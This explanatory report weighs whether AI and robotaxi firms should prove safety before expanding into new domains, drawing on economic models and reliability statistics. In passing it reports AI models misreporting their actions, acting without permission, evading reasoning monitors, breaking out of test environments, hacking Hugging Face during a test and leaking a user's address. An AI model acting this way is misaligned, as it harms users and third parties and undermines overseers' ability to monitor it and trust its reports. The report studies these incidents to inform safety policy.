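# Expansion into new domains before safety in current ones is established

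## What it means to expand before safety is established

Companies that make AI systems, self-driving cars and other new technologies often expand into new uses while the safety of their existing products is still in question. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour in testing, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The next day it unveiled Dots, a line of always-on personal agents (AI systems that take actions, such as browsing, buying or running code, rather than only answering questions). TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that Dots run on the existing model, GPT-6 Astra.

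The two decisions are consistent, because OpenAI judged one model unfit for release and another fit. But *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra had come out only that month. The company was deploying it on people's live accounts before anyone had much experience with it in ordinary use. Judging such a move requires a few precise terms.

### Terms

A *domain* is a set of tasks, users and conditions in which a product works. For a restaurant, cooking meals that guests eat at the table within minutes is one domain. In software, text chat is one domain and browsing the web on a user's behalf is another. For Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, city streets and freeways are separate domains, and it offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

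*Expansion* means offering a product, or a new one built on the same technology, in a domain where the firm has not operated before. The restaurant expands when it starts selling its soup in sealed jars. Filling more tables is growth, which usually accompanies expansion but is distinct from it. Outsiders can miss an expansion when the product keeps its name. ChatGPT began as text chat. In July 2025, OpenAI gave it its own computer and the ability to work through websites (*Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). ChatGPT Work, added later, acts across a user's apps and files and can work on one project for hours (The Next Web, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*).

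*Exposure* is how much a product has been used, measured in units such as meals served, miles driven or hours an agent has run. A *safety record* is the number of harmful events in real use relative to exposure, such as three cases of food poisoning in 200,000 meals. *Safety maturity* is how well the people in charge know, measure, reduce and watch a product's hazards, not how few accidents it has had so far. In a mature kitchen, someone logs the fridge temperatures, and a cook who finds the fridge warm reports it even if nobody has fallen ill.

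A *gate* is a rule that forbids a step of expansion until the firm has shown specified evidence of safety. For example, a health inspector may have to approve a canning process before the first jar goes on sale. A regulator can also impose a gate on a domain that a firm has already entered. California did this in November 2026 when it restricted Waymo's freeway driving and set conditions for resuming it, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Gates differ from *staged release*, in which a firm, usually by its own choice, opens a product to small groups first and widens access as results come in. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities this way, starting with a small group of testers, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

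### Two questions

The factual question is whether expansion makes a firm's earlier products less safe than they would otherwise have been, and the policy question is whether a firm should have to show a safety record before expanding.

The factual question is difficult mostly because of the words "than they would otherwise have been". Firms tend to expand while their existing business is growing, so accidents can rise simply because exposure does. Suppose a chatbot company doubles its chatbot use in the year it launches an agent, and harmful chatbot events go from 100 to 180. The count rises by 80%, but the rate falls by 10%. The lower rate doesn't show that the launch left chatbot safety unharmed, because the rate might have fallen further without it. Answering the question requires an estimate of what would have happened that year without the launch, which nobody observed.

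Knowing whether expansion made the chatbot more dangerous does not settle whether there should be a gate. Someone might accept that the chatbot got slightly more dangerous and still oppose a gate because the agent prevents more harm than it adds, or because a less careful rival would take over the market. A gate may also be worth having even if the chatbot is wholly unaffected, because it could protect the agent's own users, who are the first people exposed to its hazards. Arguments about expansion often switch between protecting the old users and protecting the new ones, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one group for evidence about the other.

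### When safety counts as established

No test result marks the point at which a product becomes safe, partly because different measures of the same product can conflict. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model past its restrictions) that sought help with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, at least when testers told them to try. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the central tension around the model is that it behaves better in tests but is harder to monitor.

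How much evidence is enough also depends on how much harm a failure would do. A 91.5% refusal rate leaves 8.5% of those test requests unrefused. Those requests matter little if other safeguards catch them or if the worst outcome is rude text, but they matter a great deal if the model can write working attacks on secure systems, as GPT-6 Astra can. Evidence about one version of a product is also only partial evidence about the next. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, did worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's own safety tests.

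*Transfer* is the degree to which safety shown in one domain holds in another. A restaurant's cooks may have served safe dinners for twenty years and know nothing about botulism, a danger in badly processed jars but rarely in freshly cooked food. Their record doesn't show that they can jar food safely.

Calling safety "established" means judging that the evidence is sufficient for a particular version of a system, in a particular domain, given the harm at stake. OpenAI, which wanted to sell Astra, made this judgement itself when it declared that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release".

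A company can have few accidents even when its safety practices are immature. Reuters reported in *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) that some OpenAI employees were raising concerns about the company's security practices even before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Far fewer people used the company's products then, so a weakness had fewer chances to cause an accident. A clean record from that period would have reflected low exposure as much as good practice.

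Conversely, a firm can have a high count of incidents because it searches hard for them. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and at a rate of 4%, 500,000 runs would produce 20,000 incidents. In some runs, the testers were trying to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic, for instance, reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to break out of a secure test environment 1.5% of the time in experiments where breaking out was the only way to solve the task. A company that ran no such experiments would have looked better because it would have had no such figure to publish.

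Crediting the whole number to diligence would be too generous, though. Mills relied on unnamed sources, and the total mixes tests with real use, so no one can work out a safety record from it. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. But many were not yet public, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that its review had gone more slowly than the company would have liked. A company that detects misbehaviour only long afterwards lacks maturity, however many incidents it counts.

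### Four routes from expansion to earlier products

Expansion can affect the safety of an earlier product in four ways. It can draw on the same safety staff and management attention, change a model or component that both products share, or connect the earlier product to new tools and new attackers. The fourth effect, and the only one that helps, is that lessons from the expansion can make the earlier product safer.

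**Shared staff and attention.** Few engineers know how a product fails, and a launch needs them on a deadline. Work on the older product has no such deadline, so it is easier to postpone. OpenAI unveiled more than 20 products and features on the day it announced Dots, according to *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* (Scribner, 2026), and it was still investigating its agents' past misconduct at the time. Outsiders can't tell from a launch schedule whether ChatGPT's safety work was postponed as a result. Managers can also delay the launch instead, as OpenAI did when it held back parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while staff strengthened its protections. A successful new product also brings in money to hire more safety staff, but the strain comes first, and new people take time to learn an old system.

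Expanding into a new domain can make an existing product less safe when the two share a model or component. AI companies commonly build several products on one model. To make a model useful as an agent, developers train it to persist through long tasks. If they then put the retrained model into the chatbot, people who only wanted answers get a more persistent model too. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was to appear in both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It was better than earlier models at finishing hard tasks without help, but less honest about which actions it had taken. It would also push ahead without asking permission, at times reaching for outside tools where that might be unsafe. ChatGPT's users would have received these problems along with the improvement, but testing stopped this version before release.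 The case makes it plausible that a shared model can spread problems this way, though it doesn't establish that the improvement caused the problems or how often such regressions get past testing.

**New tools and new attackers.** A model that can only write text can do harm only through what people do with the text. If the same model can send email, it can do harm directly by sending a mistaken message. OpenAI says Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Each connection also lets more strangers reach the model, since anyone who can get an email or a web page in front of an agent can attempt *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in that content to get the agent to follow them.

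Such connections can harm older systems even without an attacker. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* recounts how someone set an AI agent's permissions wrongly at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's long-established cloud computing business. The agent deleted and recreated a live environment, and a 13-hour outage followed. Other incidents are harder to assign to a new or an existing domain. Muse, the personal agent of Facebook's owner Meta, gave a user's home address without permission to a person on Facebook Marketplace and invited that person over, TechSpot reported. The agent was new, but it made the error inside a much older product that other people use without an agent.

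Firms can limit these connections. When Dots do unrequested background research, they use read-only tools, which cannot send messages or alter the user's apps. Dots need the user's approval to make purchases, and they leave password changes to the user.

Earlier in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents working together on a cybersecurity test hacked the AI company Hugging Face to try to improve their results. OpenAI then built "honeypots" around the hardest tasks from that test, as bait to reveal whether a model attacks the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, took the bait in 56% of the tests that simulated the original setting, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitors that can pause a task in ChatGPT or Codex and ask the user to review the action, so some of what it learned from agents reached the older product.

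That is a real improvement on a known failure, but it is weaker evidence about unknown failures because OpenAI designed the test with the incident in mind. Improvements also don't necessarily carry over to later models. Within the same month, the company had a successor model that was worse at staying within its permissions.

Whether the three harmful routes outweigh the one helpful one depends on the size of each effect, which varies from launch to launch. Dots launched on a model already in use, so it brought no new model to ChatGPT's users, and the likelier dangers lay in the connections and the demands on staff. A new model released into every product at once would have the opposite risk profile. The effects also arrive at different times. Staff are busiest around a launch and the connections open immediately, while lessons come only after something has gone wrong and someone has understood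 it. An earlier product could therefore become less safe for some months and end up safer than before, and a study that stopped early or started late would capture only one of these changes.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic theory can show the direction of a firm's incentives under given assumptions, but not their strength. Statistical analysis of operating records can show how much exposure is needed to support a claim of safety, which matters most to anyone designing a gate for expansion. Experiments on AI models are the best way to isolate a cause, because researchers can train a model for a new ability, hold everything else fixed and measure what happens to its old behaviour, but they provide little evidence about the effects of overworked staff.

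Studies of firms that grew or diversified capture staff and management across many companies and years. But firms choose when to expand, so those that did may already have differed from the rest, and most made nothing like AI. The histories of robotaxis and AI products are more relevant, but there are few of them, and much of the data comes from the companies themselves. Transport and banking rules that already tie growth to a track record can show whether such a requirement is workable, what it costs and how firms get around it. How far those findings apply to AI depends on whether an AI product's hazards stay stable long enough for its track record to be informative.

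## What economic theory predicts

Economic models of how employees divide their effort help predict when a launch will draw people away from an older product's safety. Economists use other models to work out how quickly a risky technology should spread to best serve society, and which rules would hold firms to that pace.

### Effort goes where the rewards are

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. One of their examples is a factory worker who makes goods and maintains the machine used to make them. If the factory pays per item, the worker has a reason to make more items and neglect the machine.

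In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the personal burden of work depends only on total effort, so more effort on one task makes added effort on any other more burdensome. If one task earns a bonus and the other earns nothing because nobody can measure it, a worker always earns more by putting effort into the bonus task. The unmeasured task therefore gets no effort, however small the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus. This works in the model because people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks.

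Launches are easy to measure, since they have dates, user numbers and revenue. Good safety work on an established product is harder to measure because it mostly results in accidents that don't happen. A company that pays and promotes people for launches should therefore expect them to put less effort into the older product, even if its managers want both. Holmstrom and Milgrom weren't writing about product safety, and their all-or-nothing result is too extreme for engineers who care about their users or fear a scandal. But effort should still shift toward launches as long as they are rewarded more than upkeep.

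The effect of unmeasured work on the best bonus can reverse if work on one task makes the other easier. In the formula for the best bonus, the numerator is B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much harder the unmeasured task gets as the employee does more of the measured one, and C₂₂ is how fast the unmeasured task gets harder as the employee does more of it. C₁₂ is positive when the tasks compete for attention, which shrinks the best bonus, possibly below zero, and negative when they help each other, which makes a larger bonus worthwhile. The second case would apply to an AI company if, for example, the monitoring software its engineers built for an agent also monitored the chatbot.

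Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest several remedies when tasks compete for a worker's attention. The employer can weaken the bonus, restrict the competing work, or split the jobs so that one person does the work that is easy to measure and another, on flatter pay, does the work that is hard to measure. Applied to expansion, splitting the jobs would mean giving the older product a safety team with no launch duties or launch bonus.

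### A worked example

A firm that splits its safety team to cover a new product can make its existing product more harmful. For illustration, suppose a product's yearly harm is 100/(1 + n), where n is the number of safety staff working on it. With ten staff, the harm is 9.1. If the firm launches a second product with the same formula and moves five of the ten staff to it, the older product's harm rises 83%, to 16.7.

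A firm that wanted to keep total harm low would still make that split once it had launched the second product. Keeping all ten people on the older product would hold its harm at 9.1 but leave the new product's harm at 100. So a worse record on the older product doesn't prove that anyone assigned the staff carelessly. The harm rose because the firm launched a second product with only ten people. Poorly chosen launch bonuses can add to the harm. If they pulled three of the five remaining people off the older product, its harm would double again, to 33.3.

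Doubling the staff to twenty, with ten for each product, would bring the older product's harm back to 9.1. Keeping the original ten would do the same if all their work counted fully for both products. If the ten were split evenly and work on one product counted half for the other, each product would have the equivalent of 7.5 staff and the older product's harm would be 11.8. The more that safety work on one product carries over to another, the more of the damage a firm can avoid without hiring.

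The example assumes that staff are interchangeable and that new hires are useful immediately, which makes hiring look more effective than it would be. It holds the number of users constant and ignores any connection between the products, such as a shared model. It also assumes diminishing returns, which strongly affect the result for large firms. Splitting a team of 100 in half would nearly double the older product's harm, but only from 0.99 to 1.96.

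### How fast a risky technology should spread

When a firm stretches its staff, other people bear some of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how fast a planner who cared about everyone would let a technology like generative AI spread. In their model, each sector can stay with an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be harmful across many sectors, and if it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot go back.

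The planner should let a sector switch when

gain from using the technology this year > μ × λ × η × cost of being stuck with it.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the current probability that a disaster is coming (μ) starts at 20%, the yearly rate at which it would then strike (λ) is 5%, and the chance that the sector can't go back (η) is 50%. Multiplying these gives the loss from being stuck a weight of 0.005. The loss itself is large because it adds up every later year of damage and lost output. For a sector where the damage is three times normal output, and with the slower of the two growth rates they try, it comes to about 193 years' worth of the sector's initial output. Multiplied by 0.005, that is almost a full year's output, while the gain in the first year is zero because the two technologies start out equally good.

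Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. After 20 quiet years, μ has fallen from 20% to about 8%, and the new technology has pulled ahead of the old one. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. With those numbers, no sector should switch for about 18 years, and full adoption should take about 40. If the new technology improves faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because the damage it could do grows with its abilities. These dates depend on guesses about the risk, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain those values are.

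Private firms would move sooner, since they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using the technology would slow them down, but a uniform tax can't change the order in which sectors switch. The firms that would bear the least damage still switch first, even if their sector is the riskiest for society. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media companies, which might profit from AI-made disinformation that damages democracy. A uniform tax can achieve the best outcome only if the sectors that are riskiest for society are also the riskiest for the firms in them. Otherwise the planner needs a different tax for each sector, or a rule that keeps the most dangerous sectors closed until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a well-chosen rule of this kind is better than no regulation.

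That supports treating domains differently, but only partly supports making expansion depend on a safety record. In this model, society learns about the danger simply because time passes, at the same speed whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does, so a firm's safety record would add no information.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changed that assumption. In its main model, harm is discovered only through use, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period, has a 40% chance of also causing harm of 3, and society counts next period's results at 90% of their value. Using it for one period loses 0.2 on average (1 − 0.4 × 3), but full use reveals whether the harm is real. If it is, society stops. There is a 60% chance that it isn't, in which case society gains another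 1 next period. That possible gain is worth 0.54 today on average (0.9 × 0.6 × 1). The total expected value is therefore 0.34, so society should use the technology even though it expects a loss in the first period.

If nobody can reverse the adoption, the same choice loses 0.38, because society bears the average loss in both periods. Gans finds that in that case a planner who expects the technology to be beneficial should hold back somewhat, while a pessimistic one may still want a limited start to learn more. He also considers learning in the laboratory, which removes the reason to hurry. But laboratory tests can miss harms that arise from how people change their behaviour, such as students losing motivation once AI can do their assignments.

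*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people can learn about both by using it and by waiting. The firm cannot scale the technology back down, and it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does. The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping the technology's scale and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives.

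The regulator bases the cap on the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself. If the firm then expands right up to the cap, society gets roughly what the regulator would have chosen. If private knowledge makes the firm stop short, that restraint is good for society too, because anything that worries a risk-loving firm should worry society more. Among rules with this guarantee, the cap is provably the only one that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. However, a cap can hold back a firm with good private evidence that its product is safe. The theory also leaves open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

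An adjustable cap would also ease a practical problem with gates, which is that a firm can't build a record on freeways while a rule keeps it off them. Under a cap, the firm could start with a few cars and be allowed to run more if its record was good.

### When the firms know more than the regulator

Any requirement for approval before expansion depends on evidence, and the firms seeking approval usually have most of it. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models a regulator who decides whether to allow an innovation after hearing from an established firm and its would-be rivals. The firms know how good each version of the innovation would be, but the regulator must rely on what they say.

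The rivals currently earn nothing, so they recommend the innovation whenever they would win the new market, even if the innovation would harm the public. The regulator therefore learns nothing about the innovation's quality from their support. The established firm has something to lose, so its recommendation is credible. But it recommends the innovation only if it would win the new market itself, and keeps quiet about improvements that would benefit a competitor.

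More competition leads to worse advice. Suppose each firm's version has an even chance of being better than the existing product, and a cautious regulator refuses permission unless persuaded otherwise. With one firm, the regulator approves the innovation half the time, which is as often as it should. With five firms, at least one version is an improvement 97% of the time, but the regulator approves only when the established firm has the best improvement, which happens 19% of the time. A regulator inclined to approve makes the opposite mistake and lets harmful innovations through.

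Callander and Li find three partial remedies: delaying the new competition, strengthening competition in the existing market, and allowing takeovers. Each improves the advice the regulator receives without requiring firms to prove anything. Their model covers innovations that are hard to reverse and excludes cases in which firms can provide hard evidence or run small experiments. A rule on expansion that relies on companies' assurances therefore has the problem Callander and Li describe, but requiring a record that outsiders can check may avoid it.

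### Approval, withdrawal and liability

Regulators can require approval before a risky product is launched or order the firm to withdraw it later, and courts can make the firm pay for the harm. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares these tools in a model with two phases. Before launch, a firm pays for tests that gradually show whether its product is good or bad. After launch, use of the product provides more evidence, possibly at a different speed. Without regulation, the firm would skip the tests, launch at once and never withdraw, because it makes the same profit whether the product is good or bad.

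The best mix depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm.

- If other people gain nothing beyond what the firm earns, liability is enough. A firm that must pay for all the harm has the same interests as society, and it will test, launch and withdraw accordingly.
- If other people gain a little, the regulator should set the approval and withdrawal standards that would be ideal for society and add some liability. The liability discourages firms from spending too long testing poor products in the hope of approval.
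- If other people gain a great deal, the danger is that firms will test too few products. The regulator should drop liability, approve on somewhat weaker evidence and be slower to order withdrawal.

Henry and his co-authors see a similar pattern in practice. Liability is the main safeguard for ordinary consumer products. Drug makers must put their products through long clinical trials but rarely face liability. Aircraft makers fall in between, with fairly lenient certification and a serious threat of lawsuits.

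If the regulator will withdraw a product once the evidence turns bad, the firm may also test for longer before launch to reduce the risk of losing it soon afterwards. In the model, this happens only if tests are cheap enough, but it is an argument for revocable permission, which some transport permits already provide.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) also finds that liability often works better than restrictions imposed in advance. When harms are discovered mainly through use, an early ban may block the wrong technology, while the prospect of paying damages makes firms weigh the risk before anyone knows how large it is. Both results assume that the firm can pay. If a disaster would cost more than the company is worth, bankruptcy limits what the company can lose, so the case for requiring approval beforehand is stronger.

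### Races and weak rules

Companies often argue that a firm that stops to check its products will lose the market to one that doesn't. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models this trade-off with a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating whether it causes harm. Every dollar spent on investigating makes the firm less likely to succeed in developing the product. When several firms compete and the winner takes the whole market, each investigates less than a monopolist would.

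Competing firms together may still investigate more than a monopolist would. If a monopolist has a 30% chance of discovering a harm and each of five competitors has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one of the five discovers it is 41%. Total investigation is more likely to rise when luck largely decides who wins, because spending on safety then does less to reduce a firm's chance of winning. This benefit applies only to harms that come with the technology itself, whoever sells it. Research by four competitors is unlikely to reveal a flaw in one company's own chatbot. The race argument is therefore most worrying for an expanding firm's older products.

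Regulation can also weaken a firm's incentive to investigate whether its product is harmful. If the product can stay on sale while its harm is unknown, and proof of harm brings a fine, the firm has no reason to investigate. It does have a reason if the regulator can ban the product without proof and leaves the firm some profit once the facts are known. A gate creates that kind of incentive because the firm needs evidence to enter the market. In the model, whatever the firm discovers becomes public, but a real company might hide a bad result, so a gate would also need disclosure rules.

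*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) showed that weak safety rules can even make products less safe. Its economic model does not include a race. One company develops a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use. Both invest in safety and share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

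Suppose the revenue is twice the product's final level of safety, the developer and the specialist split it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product reaches a safety level of 1.0 and each company earns 0.75. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.9, which is below the level it already reaches. The developer can now add nothing and leave the specialist to add all 0.9. Safety falls to 0.9, the developer's earnings rise to 0.9, and the specialist's drop to 0.09.

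Rules for both companies fix this. If the developer must add at least 0.6 and the final product must reach 1.2, each company adds 0.6 and earns 0.84. The product is safer and both companies are better off than without rules, because neither can leave the work to the other.

This suggests that a gate on expansion should cover the shared model as well as the new product. If the rule applied only to the company that turned the model into a robot controller, the developer could spend less on the model's safety, which would make every older product built on it less safe.

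### Where the models disagree

The models on the pace and control of new technology reach different conclusions largely because they start from different assumptions.

| Model | Can society go back? | How does harm come to light? | Who bears the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Not always | As time passes | Society, and firms in part |
| Gans | Yes in one version, no in another | Through use or in the laboratory | Society as a whole |
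| Koh and Sanguanmoo | No | Through use and as time passes | Society, more than the firm |
| Callander and Li | Hardly | Firms already know | Mostly society |
| Henry and colleagues | Yes, by withdrawal | Through tests, then through use | Society, unless the firm is liable |

Requiring a company to establish safety before it expands is more valuable when mistakes are harder to undo, which depends on the domain. A company can switch off an agent that runs on its own computers, but it can't make a stranger forget the home address that Meta's Muse gave away. Sometimes reversal is possible but expensive, as when schools have reorganised their teaching around a chatbot. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study such cases and work out when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision.

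Recent incidents give mixed evidence on whether learning about hazards requires deployment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had caused such a break-in, while Muse made its mistake with a real user. A gate prevents little learning if tests would reveal the important hazards anyway, but if most of them appear only in ordinary use, a regulator will learn more from a small, closely watched release than from a longer wait.

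How far a firm will protect people without a rule requiring it depends on who bears the harm. Customers of the older product can leave if they notice it getting worse, which gives the firm a reason to look after them. Pedestrians near a driverless car and people who receive an AI agent's emails aren't customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. They depend on liability or regulation for protection, and an expansion can expose them to a product they never chose to use.

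## What an operating record can and cannot prove

A gate or an adjustable cap works only if someone can tell from a product's record how dangerous the product is. Serious accidents are rare, so a product can keep a clean record for a long time and still be much more dangerous than what it replaces.

### The rule of three

Suppose a product causes harmful events independently of one another at a steady average rate r. The chance of seeing no events in n units of use is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. At any higher rate, n units of use without an event would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as the 95% upper limit on the rate, a shortcut called the *rule of three*.

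California requires 50,000 test miles in each phase, along with other evidence, before a company can deploy self-driving cars commercially, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). If a developer drove those miles without an injury crash, the upper limit on its crash rate would be 3/50,000, or 60 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's *Safety Impact* puts the human rate at 3.77 per million miles on the kinds of city streets its taxis use. The clean record would therefore rule out only cars more than about 16 times as dangerous as human drivers. A car as dangerous as a human driver would complete 50,000 miles without an injury crash 83% of the time, and a car ten times as dangerous would do so 15% of the time.

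To bring the upper limit down to the human rate of 3.77 per million miles, the developer would need about 800,000 clean miles (3 divided by that rate). For crashes that seriously injure or kill someone, the human rate is 0.21 per million miles, so the developer would need about 14 million clean miles.

The same arithmetic applies to software. If an agent completes 10,000 tasks without wrongly deleting a file, the upper limit is 3 wrongful deletions per 10,000 tasks. If a company then ran a million tasks a day, up to 300 wrongful deletions daily would still be consistent with the test result.

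The assumption of independence matters more for AI than for cars. A million chats in which nobody tried a particular prompt injection provide no evidence about that attack, and once someone discovers it, it may work on every copy of the model. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when an assessor doubts that test results are independent, additional tests without failures can eventually reduce confidence that the failure rate is low. This can't happen if the assessor also thinks the software might be perfect.

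### Showing that a car kills fewer people

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to deaths. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

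That assumes no deaths. With one death, the upper limit becomes about 4.7/n, and the fleet needs about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers, rather than no worse, takes far more miles if the difference is small. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving it. If the rate were only 5% lower, the fleet would need 215 billion. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and the company says that is still too few for a statistically significant result on deaths.

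Regulators therefore could not demand statistical proof about deaths before allowing a new kind of car on the road. Kalra and Paddock recommend other kinds of testing, pilot schemes, and rules that change as evidence arrives.

### Counting warning signs instead

A *precursor event* is a frequent, less serious event that can lead to a rare, serious one, such as an emergency stop that narrowly avoids a collision. Kalra and Paddock's formula requires about 96 events to estimate any rate to within 20%. A fleet with the same death rate per mile as human drivers would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to record 96 deaths. If its cars braked hard once every 1,000 miles, it would record 96 hard stops in 96,000 miles.

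But the number of precursors is only half of the calculation:

rate of harm = rate of precursors × share of precursors that end in harm.

Suppose a car makes 1,000 hard stops per million miles, and one in 1,000 ends in an injury. An update halves the number of hard stops, but the car now brakes later, and one hard stop in 250 ends in an injury. The precursor count has improved by 50%, but injuries have doubled from one to two per million miles.

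A precursor can stand in for serious harm only if the share of precursors that end in harm is known and stays about the same between the things being compared. The precursor also has to come before most of the harm. For example, a car that fails to see a pedestrian doesn't brake at all, so a count of hard stops would miss the most dangerous kind of error.

*Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a comparison of hard braking with 4.5 years of crash records at eight intersections with traffic lights. Intersections with more hard braking tended to have more rear-end crashes. This pattern is a good reason to use hard braking to find dangerous intersections, but a weaker reason to use it to compare a self-driving car with a human driver, because automated vehicles change how traffic brakes.

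### The limits of testing

When a failure would be catastrophic, the acceptable rate can be too low for any practical test to confirm. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical aircraft systems have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

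Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no earlier opinion about a system should conclude when it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, the system has an even chance of running cleanly for another 1,000. Even odds of a billion more clean hours would require a billion clean hours first, which would take one machine about 114,000 years. Even odds are also a low standard, and 1,000 clean hours give 95% confidence of only about 53 more.

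Fixing faults as they appear makes a system more reliable, but by less and less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated average time between failures rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total amount of testing rose nearly 12-fold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the system for a long time again.

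A company might point to its history with other products instead. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. If the observer again starts with no opinion, its chance of succeeding next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By that formula, a firm that had safely entered ten new domains would have a 92% chance of safely entering an eleventh, provided the eleventh is like the other ten.

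Littlewood and Strigini's solution is to design the rest of the system so that nobody has to rely on the software that heavily. British nuclear guidelines at the time didn't let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms. For an AI agent, a spending limit enforced by the user's bank could serve the same purpose.

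### Letting exposure grow with the record

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) works out how much longer a system can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds some agreed level. This is a more modest aim than proving that the system is safe for its whole life.

The assessor first estimates the probability that the system has no design fault that could cause a mishap. Design reviews and tests might justify an estimate of 90%, for example. The assessor doesn't have to estimate how dangerous the system would be if it did have a fault, because Bishop and colleagues use whatever assumption gives the most pessimistic answer. This approach is called *conservative Bayesian inference*.

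Suppose a system runs for a year without a mishap, and its owner wants to run it for five more years at the same scale. Suppose also that of 1,000 designs like it, 900 are sound and 100 are faulty. If the faulty ones were very dangerous, nearly all of them would fail in the first year, so a design that survived would almost certainly be sound. If they were barely dangerous, few would fail in the next five years either. The worst case is in between, when a faulty design has about a 69% chance of getting through a year. About 69 faulty designs then survive the first year, and about 58 of them fail during the next five. Those 58 are 6% of the 969 designs still running after the first year, so the owner can be at least 94% confident of five more years without a mishap.

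Only the ratio of future use to past use matters, so 10,000 clean miles would justify the same confidence in the next 50,000. Bishop and colleagues call the most future use that can be justified at the required confidence the *confidence horizon*. It grows with every clean mile, which lets a firm expand in steps. In one of their examples, the assessor is 80% confident in the design beforehand and requires 90% confidence in each step, which gives a horizon of three times past use. One test car that runs cleanly for a month justifies running three cars for the next month. If those three run cleanly, and nine cars then do so for a third month, the fleet will have 13 clean car-months. That supports another 39 car-months, or a little over four months for nine cars.

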